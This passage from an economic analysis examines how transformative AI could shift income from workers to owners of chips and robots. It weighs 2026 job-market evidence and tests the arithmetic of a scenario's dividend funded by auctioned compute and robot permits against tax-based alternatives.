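The argument assumes that skill and compute are the only scarce inputs. Workers in such a zone would also need land, energy and tools, and would have to bid for them against the owners of robot factories. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and land rents together would still rise. But that combined rise could come from rents alone, which would not help someone who rents a home and owns no land.

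The result also does not protect individual workers. If compute is the limiting factor, automation spreads gradually and people have time to change tasks. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better software, a breakthrough can automate an occupation's last remaining task and suddenly cut its wages. Workers whose tasks still resist automation may earn large but temporary premiums.

### Why hardware owners could collect most of the income

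Restrepo treats chips, energy and machinery as a single input. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates AI software from the physical capital it runs on and controls. In its model, production needs physical capital and instructions, and the instructions can come from people or from AI. Extra instructions cannot make up for a lack of physical capital.

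A developer can copy a trained AI model onto all available chips almost instantly, but building new chips and robots takes time. Once AI can do all essential work, instructions from people and software become abundant, and the supply of machines limits production. Growiec and colleagues conclude that physical capital's share of income then approaches 100 percent, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero.

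If a city had 1,000 driverless taxis and several programs that could drive them equally well, the software companies would undercut one another, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing. Whoever owned the taxis would keep most of the fares. By this reasoning, AI developers would become the main winners only if they also owned large amounts of compute or robots. Their software could still earn a great deal until the shortage of machines becomes the main limit on output.

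The conclusion depends on how much competition there is, which the model does not specify. Growiec and colleagues assume only that each input earns roughly what it contributes. If a single company had the only program good enough to drive the taxis, it could demand most of the fares, leaving taxi owners little better off than the drivers they had replaced.

Physical capital can also be the bottleneck without being very expensive. If robots can build more robots, competition may keep the return on each one modest, and their owners would receive most of the income because they own so many. Unusually high returns would then go to owners of whatever is hardest to expand, perhaps land or electricity. The difference between income from owning many robots and income from owning something scarce matters for deciding what to tax.

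### Who owns capital now

Nearly everyone can work, but some people own vast amounts of capital and many own hardly any. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues report estimates by Trammell and Patel (2025) for the United States:

| What people receive or own | Gini coefficient |
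|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Publicly traded shares | Above 0.9 |

Ownership of technology startups is even more unequal. For comparison, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all shares in equal amounts.

If nearly all income came from capital and ownership stayed as it is, income would become about as unequal as the returns to capital are now. The wealth figure may understate that inequality because it includes homes, which give their owners somewhere to live but no part of the profits from compute and robots. Share ownership is a better measure, though even shareholders may have invested in companies that don't earn those profits.

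### How workers could still come out ahead

Cheaper goods would let people buy more with the same wage. The calculations of total pay already include this on average, because they adjust for prices, but households buy different things. Suppose a family spends half its budget on housing and half on goods that become 90 percent cheaper. The same purchases would cost the family 20 percent less in total if housing costs rose by 50 percent, but 5 percent more if housing costs doubled.

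In early 2026, the Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 French firms about generative AI. Genre and Parpais report that the firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices.

Pensions and other savings would give many workers some of the owners' gains. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the return to capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. An office worker who keeps a job at the lower wage would need savings of more than six times annual pay for the extra return to offset the lost wages. A jump in share prices could reduce that amount, but the model does not include one.

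Small savings would matter more during explosive growth. If investments returned 30 percent a year, $10,000 would grow to about $138,000 in ten years. This is perhaps the best reason to think moderate savers would do well without new policy. People with no savings would not benefit from these returns, and savers who lose their jobs early may have to spend their money before the growth arrives.

People may also keep paying for human work. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as possible examples, and note that spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen close to zero even though motor vehicles and motorboats overtook them. If human services received a fifth of all spending in an economy ten times as large as today's, and workers got all of that money, total pay would more than triple.

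Restrepo is less hopeful about such jobs. He thinks people may keep doing some non-essential work, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating, so their wages would not rise. His argument fails if customers want a person no matter how good the machine is, and economists cannot work out from theory how much customers would pay for one.

Growiec and colleagues find a better outcome for workers if some essential tasks always need people. Workers move into those tasks, where their labour becomes scarce and earns high pay. Physical capital keeps a stable share of income, labour eventually receives nearly all the rest, and inequality falls back towards its level before AI. But the share going to AI software could be high for a long time first, so labour's eventual recovery would not help everyone who loses a job in the meantime.

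### Evidence from the job market in 2026

AI has not caused a general loss of jobs so far, but young people have found it harder to get hired in occupations that AI can affect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using records from the US payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could affect.

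Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

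Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. The declines came mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to assist with their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This pattern fits the distinction between AI that substitutes for workers and AI that complements them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace the textbook knowledge of new graduates more easily than the practical knowledge of older workers.

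They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK.

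The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. It does report an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. It says the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, and that some companies blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons.

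The French firms in Genre and Parpais's survey expect AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. But the Banque de France (2026) finds that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Successful firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so this finding doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

US office employment as a whole has also fallen, but AI is only one of several likely causes. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services has fallen since late 2022, after growing steadily in the 2010s. These industries account for over 40 percent of US GDP, and their output is still growing. The institute attributes the losses to companies correcting for pandemic overhiring, streamlining operations and automating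 more work, partly with AI.

None of these studies measures how income divides between workers and owners, and a hiring gap among young people could exist even if the labour share barely moved. Korinek and colleagues consider the small effects so far consistent with both their modest and their extreme scenario. Almost all of the difference between the two appears after 2027.

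## Paying a dividend from auctioned compute and robot permits

If most income comes from machines, a government that wants to share it can tax the machines' owners, become an owner itself, or charge for the right to add more machines. Plan A uses the last option. Countries agree to cap the number of AI chips and robots each may add in a year, companies bid for permits to add them, and the US government pays most of the proceeds to American adults in equal amounts.

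The cap is mainly meant to limit the dangers of very fast growth, not to raise money. For the same reason, the countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that all sides monitor, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten.

### How a cap creates something to sell

Suppose five businesses each want one more robot. A robot costs $50,000 to build, including a normal profit for its maker. Over its working life, after running costs, it would be worth $400,000 to a warehouse, $300,000 to a farm, $250,000 to a hospital, $150,000 to a builder and $60,000 to a hotel. Without a cap, each business buys one. Competition between robot makers keeps the price at $50,000, and the buyers gain $910,000 in total.

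Now suppose the government allows only three new robots. It raises the price of a permit until three bidders are left. The hotel drops out at $10,000 and the builder at $100,000, so the warehouse, the farm and the hospital pay $100,000 each and the government collects $300,000. The winners still gain $500,000, and the remaining $110,000 is lost because two useful robots never get built.

The $100,000 is economic rent, since the maker would have supplied the robot for $50,000. The cap creates this rent with or without an auction. If the government gave the permits away, the three businesses would keep the $300,000.

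Owners of older robots also gain, because the cap makes their machines scarce. They pay nothing on those machines if permits are required only for adding robots. If the number of robots doubles in the first year, half of all robots at year's end will be older ones. A yearly fee on every robot would also charge these owners, but they would have more reason to fight it.

In general, the revenue is:

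revenue = number of permits × (value of one more robot − cost of building it)

This makes the revenue sensitive to how profitable automation is. If robots turn out to be worth half as much, the cost of building them does not halve, so the gap between their value and their cost shrinks by more than half.

| Value of a robot to each buyer | Robots sold without a cap | Permit price with three permits | Revenue |
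|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 5 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Half of that | 4 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 30 percent of that | 3 | $0 | $0 |

In the last row the cap has no effect, because nobody wants a fourth robot at $50,000. A dividend funded by permit auctions would disappear, even though three robots would still be working and earning money for their owners.

### The scenario's figures

The cap in Plan A is loose by ordinary standards. Bayesian Investor quotes a passage that limits robot and compute production to "4x annual growth", while Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise the 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the limit as one doubling of growth a year. In 2032, the US may have 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 AI chips. Businesses want more, and a robot permit costs around $200,000.

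Both descriptions could be right if the number of machines may quadruple but output, which also needs buildings, power and people, can only double. The scenario's figures for compute fit a doubling better. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a detailed reading of the October text, the US gets 35 percent of the world's allowance of compute and robots. Its 5 billion H100s in 2032 would therefore mean about 14 billion worldwide. The scenario has 60 billion in 2034, so the total roughly doubles each year.

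US output grows by about 50 percent in 2032, by a little over 80 percent in 2033, and at roughly that rate until 2039. These rates are consistent with the 85 percent that Rodriguez and Cox report for 2032–33, and roughly consistent with the 200-fold rise in world output during the 2030s. Growth of 50 percent followed by seven years at 85 percent multiplies output by about 111. If the whole world grew at the US rate, its output would rise 200-fold over the decade if it also grew by a total of about 80 percent across 2030 and 2031.

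Employment is less clear. Rodriguez and Cox report that 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Hamamoto finds an employment rate of 52 percent in 2033 and 17 percent in 2038. The AI Futures Project revised the scenario after its July release, which may explain the difference. By either figure, most people who still had jobs in 2033 have lost them by 2038.

The dividend amounts also changed. At the launch, Alexander put the dividend at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The version Hamamoto read has $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million by 2035 and an income floor of $10 million by 2040. These yearly amounts are in 2025 dollars, so they already account for price changes. Every American adult receives the payments, while people in other countries receive far less.

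An income of $1 million a year in 2025 dollars would still not buy what a millionaire can buy today. Hamamoto points to a footnote in which automation makes goods and office work very cheap while land and other things in fixed supply become more expensive. Adjusting for inflation averages these price changes together. Someone with $1 million a year could afford a vast quantity of manufactured goods but might not get a house by the sea, because everyone else bidding for it would have the same income.

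Benzinga and Hamamoto both say that most of the permit fees would go to the dividend, but neither gives an exact percentage. Mowshowitz gives no percentage for defence. If the dividend takes more than half of the fees, less than half is left for defence and everything else.

### Do the sums add up?

The US has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $45,000 a year would cost about $12 trillion annually. That is about 40 percent of current US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion, and far more than the roughly $7 trillion the federal government now spends.

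The permits could plausibly raise this much. If each new robot needs one permit at $200,000, and the number of robots doubles to 80 million during 2032, the government sells 40 million permits for $8 trillion. If the number instead quadruples to 80 million, it sells 60 million for $12 trillion. Compute permits would add to this. In the doubling case, they would have to raise at least $4 trillion, or about $1,600 for each H100's worth of new computing power, to bring the total to $12 trillion. Total fees would be between $12 trillion and $24 trillion, since the dividend is more than half of them. Even 1 percent of the lower figure would give defence $120 billion a year.

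Bayesian Investor thinks $200,000 is low for a permit, given the scenario's other assumptions. Binder's example of a robot that works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour supports this. Such a robot would save its owner about $260,000 a year, so the permit would pay for itself in nine months. However, 80 million robots working around the clock would put in more than twice as many hours as all US workers do now, which might make an hour of robot work worth much less than $30. At $10 an hour, the permit would take over two years to pay for itself.

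The later amounts are harder to accept. Their share of GDP would depend on how much the economy has grown before 2032. The table starts with a 2031 GDP of either $35 trillion, after ordinary growth, or $60 trillion, if the boom began in 2030. In both cases it assumes growth of 50 percent in 2032 and 85 percent a year afterwards.

| Year | Yearly dividend per adult | Total cost | Share of GDP, slow start | Share of GDP, early boom |
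|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $45,000 | $12 trillion | 23 percent | 14 percent |
| 2035 | $1 million | $270 trillion | 81 percent | 47 percent |
| 2040 | $10 million | $2,700 trillion | 37 percent | 22 percent |

Between 2032 and 2035 the dividend rises 22-fold, but output rises only about sixfold. If the number of new machines doubled each year, there would be eight times as many in 2035 as in 2032, so the average fee per machine would have to almost triple to produce that dividend. More machines normally make an additional one less valuable, so the fee could rise only if AI improved so quickly that each robot and chip became worth much more. Something like this happens in the scenario. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, when machines do 85 percent of all work by economic value, up from 20 percent in 2032.

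Growth this fast also limits how much an economy can pay out. By the simple growth formula used earlier, growing 85 percent a year requires reinvesting half of output, even if capital produces 1.8 times its own value every year. A dividend of 81 percent of GDP would be possible only if recipients saved a large part of it and lent it back to companies. A dividend of 47 percent would barely be possible, because wages, defence and other public spending also have to come from what remains.

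The launch version's dividend of $1.6 million in 2035 would have cost $432 trillion, more than the whole of GDP with a slow start. These shares of GDP are rough, since consumer prices might fall faster than other prices in GDP, which would make the dividend cheaper to fund. But $45,000 in 2032 follows fairly directly from the scenario's permit prices, while $1 million in 2035 requires an early boom, rising fees and a lot of saving.

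### Doubts about the growth

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Plan A's growth figure is above that range, and some of the sharpest criticism of the plan is about its economics.

Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50 percent growth in a single year. Pethokoukis thinks even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. In a later article, *The Robotics Bottleneck* (2026), he argues that humanoid robots may still be in the very early days of commercial use. To reach 80 million robots in 2032, the US would need about 20,000 in 2026 if the number quadrupled every year, or 1.25 million if it only doubled. The target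 therefore requires several years of very fast growth in robot production before the cap takes effect.

Richard Ngo doubts that AI progress will spread through the whole economy as quickly as it does in the scenario. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to begin. He attributes the disagreement to opposite intuitions about whether superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, replies to Ngo that slow adoption won't matter for long once AI is advanced enough. A reader of his review who installs AI systems for a living disagrees, arguing that liability, procurement and unwritten knowledge within organisations take human effort to work through, and that better models have so far increased the demand for people who can do it.

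Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, answered Ngo partly by pointing to a supplement that separates the plan's hopes from its realistic elements. Another critic took Plan A for a simple pause. Larsen replied that it scales AI quickly to the level of top human experts and pauses only then, while the world is already changing. This also weakens Lee's objection. The boom of the 2030s happens before superintelligence arrives, so it depends on AI that can do what experts do and robots that can do what other workers do, not on all-powerful machines. Those are still large assumptions, but economists make the same ones in models of full automation.

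Mowshowitz thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. That is reasonable for the agreement with China, which Plan A justifies by the dangers of AI, but not for the dividend, whose size comes almost entirely from the growth.

Economists outside this debate mostly side with the sceptics. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in one year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20 percent. Plan A's growth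 in 2032 would be more than three times the bet's 15 percent threshold.

Epoch AI, which built the *GATE* simulator, has moved in the other direction. Its researchers found explosive growth under a wider range of assumptions than they had expected, and they worry that adding more and more bottlenecks just forces a model to produce the desired answer. But GATE also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, most of US GDP. OpenAI's Stargate project has commitments of $500 billion, 2% of that amount. Either investors are making an enormous mistake or the model leaves out something that holds them back.

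### The dividend at 10 percent growth

Growth of 10 percent a year would be faster than almost any economist expects, but it would make a much larger dividend possible. GDP would rise from $35 trillion in 2031 to about $39 trillion in 2032, $51 trillion in 2035 and $83 trillion in 2040. The size of the dividend would depend on how much of that output the permits bring in.

| Share of GDP paid out as dividend | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 |
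|---|---|---|---|
| 23 percent, as in Plan A's first year with a slow start | $33,000 | $44,000 | $70,000 |
| 5 percent | $7,100 | $9,500 | $15,300 |
| 2 percent | $2,900 | $3,800 | $6,100 |

The first row is too generous because it assumes that companies would pay the same share of GDP for permits whether the economy grows at 10 percent or 50 percent. Slower growth would normally mean that robots are less useful or harder to build, and both reduce what a company will bid. If the number of robots would grow by less than the cap allows even without a cap, robot permits would sell for nothing.

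A cap on compute might still raise some money. The capacity of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months, so a limit of one doubling a year would already slow that growth. But Trammell and Korinek estimate that US spending on all information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of GDP. Even permit fees equal to all of that spending would pay for no more than the bottom row of the table, $3,000 a year, which is useful but not enough to live on.

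People would also need less help at 10 percent growth, at least on average. Tabarrok (2026) calculates in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* how far labour's share could fall before workers as a group were worse off than with 2 percent growth and no AI. After ten years of 5 percent growth, GDP would be 34 percent larger than in the no-AI case, and labour's share could fall from 60 to about 45 percent. After ten years of 10 percent growth, GDP would be more than twice as large, and labour's share could fall to about 28 percent. Individual workers could still lose all their pay, and a permit dividend of a few thousand dollars would replace little of it.

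Permits therefore work best as a revenue source in the most extreme case. They would raise enormous sums if demand for machines far exceeded the cap, but very little if AI put many people out of work without causing a boom. A government that wanted to protect people in both cases would need a second source of funds.

### Whether permits need intrusive government

The technology investor and writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but considers its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks the restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US constitution, which protect free speech and limit searches. He would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve explosively and escape control. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, also warns against expanding the state's power in the name of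 transparency.

The authors replied to Krier that they don't propose nationalising AI companies. They added that the government already has strong powers over these companies, such as export controls, and that the plan would make the use of those powers more visible. Mowshowitz compares the restrictions with income tax reporting, the war on drugs and the COVID-19 lockdowns, all of which he considers more intrusive.

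Alexander's more specific answer is that AI chips are unlike ordinary electronics. An H100 costs $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so a phone or laptop that costs less can't contain one. Alexander expects the rules to move chips from about the 50th percentile of US industries to the 95th in how heavily they are regulated, without much effect on anyone else's freedom. The supply chain makes regulation easier, because a handful of factories make the advanced chips and a single Dutch company makes the machines those factories need. In the scenario, governments track the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, which is about $18 million worth of chips.

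This reply is fairly convincing for compute permits, because a government can count chips as they leave the factory without inspecting anyone's home. It is less convincing for robots, which supply most of the money in 2032 if the estimates above are right. Many more companies can assemble a robot than can make an advanced chip, and governments would first have to agree on what a robot is. Bayesian Investor expects serious disputes over that definition. A driverless tractor, a warehouse arm and a humanoid might each do the work of several people, and a manufacturer would redesign its product to fall outside the rule if that saved $200,000. Confining AI-run industry to special zones would make inspection easier, but only for work that can move there, which excludes cleaning offices and caring for patients.

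### A cap holds back the growth it taxes

In the example with five businesses, limiting robots to three reduced the value produced by $110,000. Changing the number of permits involves a trade-off between revenue and output.

| Permits | Price of each | Revenue | Total gain from robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
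| 4 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $900,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $910,000 |

Revenue is highest with two permits, but the robots produce the most value with five. A government that relied on permit fees would, like a monopolist, earn more by selling less. Voters who lived on the dividend might support a tight cap, because loosening it could reduce their payments in the short run. Companies that had already bought permits would also oppose a looser cap, since it would make their permits less valuable.

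People would pay for part of their own dividend through higher prices, because goods cost more when a cap limits the number of robots at work. Without the cap, competition would give people much of the same gain through lower prices. The advantage of an equal dividend is that it also reaches people who have lost all other income, whereas low prices most help those with the most to spend.

A cap that slowed annual growth from 150 percent, the rate in Alexander's example of uncontrolled growth, to 85 percent would reduce output after seven years by seven-eighths. Output would grow 74-fold instead of 610-fold.

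The usual defence is that Plan A would cap growth for safety even if permits raised nothing. Selling the permits therefore doesn't slow growth any further, and giving them away would only enrich the companies that received them. This argument holds as long as governments set the cap on safety grounds and treat the revenue as a bonus, but it weakens once hundreds of millions of people depend on the money. One safeguard would be to set the cap by a rule that the treasury cannot change.

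Bayesian Investor expects the robot cap to slow growth considerably and to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would cut China's lead over the US in robots, while the US would object to one based on how many robots each country already has. Within the US, Democrats might demand a strict cap to protect jobs, while Republicans might demand a loose one to create wealth. Bayesian Investor therefore suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

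Bayesian Investor's median forecast for a large shock to the job market, without regulation, is 2031, a year before the first dividend payment in Plan A. The US could start sooner by introducing its own robot cap and auctioning the permits without waiting for China. But a cap in one country gives companies a reason to build their robot factories elsewhere, which would reduce demand for permits and therefore the dividend.

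## Paying a dividend from taxes

Taxes can pay for a dividend without a cap on machines, and they bring in money whether or not AI causes a boom. If the tax falls on capital income, a short formula gives the size of the payment:

dividend per adult = tax rate × capital share × output per adult

The US produces about $115,000 per adult a year. With a capital share of 40 percent and a 25 percent tax on capital income, the dividend would be about $11,500 a year. If output rose tenfold and the capital share reached 90 percent, the dividend at the same tax rate would be about $259,000. The last column below uses a rate of 15 percent. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes the federal government would collect that share of extra capital income from AI under current law.

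| | Output per adult | Capital share | Dividend at 25 percent | Dividend at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $115,000 | 40 percent | $11,500 | $6,900 |
| Twice today's output | $230,000 | 60 percent | $34,500 | $20,700 |
| Ten times today's output | $1,150,000 | 90 percent | $259,000 | $155,000 |

### What the money already pays for

Governments already tax capital income and spend the proceeds. If the federal government now collects 15 percent of capital income, raising the rate to 25 percent would bring in only about $4,600 more per adult. The rest of the $11,500 dividend would have to come out of existing programmes.

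The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $26,000 per adult. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every person $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost more than $5 trillion, which is nearly all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

Tenfold output would not necessarily leave money for a dividend. If existing programmes cost the same as now after inflation, they would take $26,000 of the $259,000 in tax per adult, leaving $233,000 for the dividend. If they grew as fast as output, they would cost $260,000 per adult and use up all of it. Taxes on pay would help only a little, because average pay per adult would rise by two thirds, from $69,000 to $115,000.

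History suggests that government spending would at least partly keep up with GDP. Dynan and colleagues find that over six decades, neither federal revenue nor spending on most programmes outside Social Security and health care has shown a trend relative to GDP. Voters in a much richer country may want better hospitals and schools as well as a dividend.

### Taxes on pay shrink with the labour share

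Revenue from taxing pay, as a share of output, is the tax rate times the labour share. An average rate of 30 percent raises 18 percent of output when labour receives 60 percent of income, but only 3 percent when labour receives 10 percent. Higher rates cannot make up the difference, since even a 100 percent rate would then raise at most 10 percent of output. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show formally that the maximum revenue from taxing pay, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches 100 percent.

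Dynan and colleagues estimate how US federal debt would change over 30 years in four milder scenarios. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projections, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent. They then add further effects of AI, assuming tax and spending laws stay the same.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, relative to GDP |
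|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | None | None | – | 175 percent |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 percent |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126 percent |
| Jobs lost, new jobs appear | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth | About 126 percent |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126 percent |

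Debt falls further in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth pay higher tax rates, 25.9 percent on average compared with 20.6 percent for all households. In the last scenario, productivity gains are twice as large and GDP is 35 percent higher instead of 16 percent, yet the government is no better off because all the extra income goes to capital and is taxed at 15 percent. If the richest fifth had received that extra income as a mixture of pay and capital income, taxed at 25.9 percent, debt would have fallen to 81 percent of GDP.

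The 15 percent rate is an average of two tax rates, reduced for evasion. New investments that earn just enough to be worth making are taxed at about 10 percent because of generous deductions. Existing assets and unusually high profits are taxed at about 28 percent, which combines the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective 9 percent tax on capital gains. The capital gains rate is low because owners can put off selling, and their heirs escape tax on gains made before they inherited. Dynan and colleagues assume that AI income divides equally between the two types, which gives 19 percent, and then subtract 4 points for evasion.

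The improvement in the debt also depends largely on Congress keeping spending growth below GDP growth. In the first scenario, slower spending growth accounts for 30 points of the 39-point improvement, while higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2. Even with the improvement, debt still rises in all four scenarios, so growth at these rates would not pay for a dividend by itself.

Some technology leaders want to move taxes from pay to capital. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, reports that OpenAI has called for relying more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains and suggested taxing automated labour, without naming a corporate tax rate. The investor Vinod Khosla would tax capital gains like pay and exempt people earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. Unlike a dividend, this exemption would not help someone who has lost all income.

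### How capable AI would have to be

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* in effect solves the dividend formula in reverse, for a payment of 11 percent of GDP, or $12,000 per adult. Its threshold, γ* (gamma star), is a multiple of the productivity of earlier automation:

γ* = [b / (Θ × (1 − c) × m)]^σ

Here b is the payment as a share of GDP, Θ (theta) is the part of AI's capital income that the government receives, c is the fraction lost to running costs, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The remaining term, m, is capital's share of income before AI improves on earlier automation:

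m = a^(1/σ) × (T × K/Y)^(1 − 1/σ)

Here, a is the share of tasks that machines do, T is the level of technology, and K/Y is capital per unit of output. The model assumes that machines do a fixed 42 percent of tasks, no new jobs appear, and people save 22 percent of output. It sets σ at 0.66, so tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* estimates that AI would need to be about 5 times as productive as pre-AI automation to fund a basic income, assuming the government receives 14.5 percent of AI profits and running costs are 50 percent. AI would reach that threshold by about 2028 if its capability doubled every year from 2025, and by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years. Raising the government's share to a third lowers the threshold to about 3 times.

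The first of these results cannot be right. A government that receives 14.5 percent of capital income and loses half of it to costs keeps 7.25 percent of that income. Even if capital earned all of GDP, this would be 7.25 percent of GDP, not 11 percent. The error arises because the formula holds capital per unit of output fixed as AI improves, which lets capital's share of income exceed 100 percent. At γ* = 5, that share would have to be about 150 percent.

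The result for a one-third share is possible, since it needs capital to receive about two thirds of income. Without the deduction for running costs, today's 14.5 percent would also be enough once capital's share reached 76 percent. The model therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its dates suggest, which is that more capable AI cannot make up for a very low tax rate because capital's share of income has a ceiling.

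### Choosing what to tax

| Tax on | What it falls on | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Normal returns and economic rent earned by companies | Report profits in a low-tax country |
| Personal capital income | Dividends, interest and gains on assets sold | Keep assets instead of selling them; move abroad |
| Wealth | All assets, whatever they earn | Undervalue private companies; move away |
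| Land | The value of a site without its buildings | Dispute how much of the value comes from buildings |
| Consumption | Spending, whatever its source | Postpone spending; buy abroad |
| Compute | Chips and data centres | Build them in another country |
| Robots | Machines that meet the legal definition | Redesign the machine; build elsewhere |
| Tokens, the units of text AI companies bill for | Use of AI models | Run a model on one's own chips; hide the price in another product |

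Taxes on personal capital income miss much of the growth in rich people's wealth, because the rich can let their assets grow without selling them. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. A wealth tax reaches those gains, but at a fixed rate it takes a smaller share of them as returns rise. A 2 percent tax on wealth takes 40 percent of a 5 percent return, but less than 7 percent of a 30 percent return. A tax on income or gains would keep up with rising returns better in a boom.

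Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources receive only about 5 percent of income. Taxing away all of that income would yield about $5,750 per adult today, and ten times as much if output rose tenfold and the share stayed the same. Energy could also be taxed, since electricity meters already measure its use.

Growiec and colleagues compare how much each of these taxes would reduce inequality if the government paid out the revenue equally. Once nearly all income comes from physical capital, as their model predicts, a 25 percent tax on capital income, paid out equally, would shrink the gap between any two people's incomes by 25 percent. This holds however large the economy grows, as long as the payment rises with capital income.

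A token tax could work better at first, because ownership of AI software is more concentrated than ownership of other capital. But its revenue would shrink as software's share of income fell. If that share fell from 10 percent of output to 1 percent, revenue from a 25 percent tax would fall from 2.5 percent of output to 0.25 percent. AI companies might also find it easier to manipulate the price of software than the rental price of machines.

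This conclusion applies only to income from software. The price of a token also covers the chips and electricity used to produce it, so a tax on the full price would fall partly on physical capital, and its revenue would not fade so completely. Taxing the chips directly is still simpler because it does not depend on how a company sells its service.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption while people still do most of the consuming. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on pay plus a tax on the wealth people already own when it begins. It leaves the reward for saving unchanged because it takes the same fraction of spending now and later. By the same logic, they would tax tokens and robot services, such as robot cleaning, only when households buy them, because a tax on factory robots discourages investment.

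The drawback of a consumption tax is that a fast-growing economy consumes a smaller share of its output. If half of output goes into new machines and capital income makes up 90 percent of output, a consumption tax needs a rate of 45 percent to raise as much as a 25 percent tax on capital income. The government would also take back 31 percent of the dividend in tax when people spent it. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect consumption taxes to reduce inequality less than taxes on capital.

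Even Korinek and Lockwood would switch to taxing capital if AI systems began to use most resources for their own purposes. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on such capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at about 4 percent. Today a 4 percent tax on capital would raise about 12 percent of output, since capital is worth about three years' output. If capital produced its own value every year, the same tax would raise only 4 percent of output, and the rest would stay invested to fund a larger payment later.

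### Whether taxing capital slows growth

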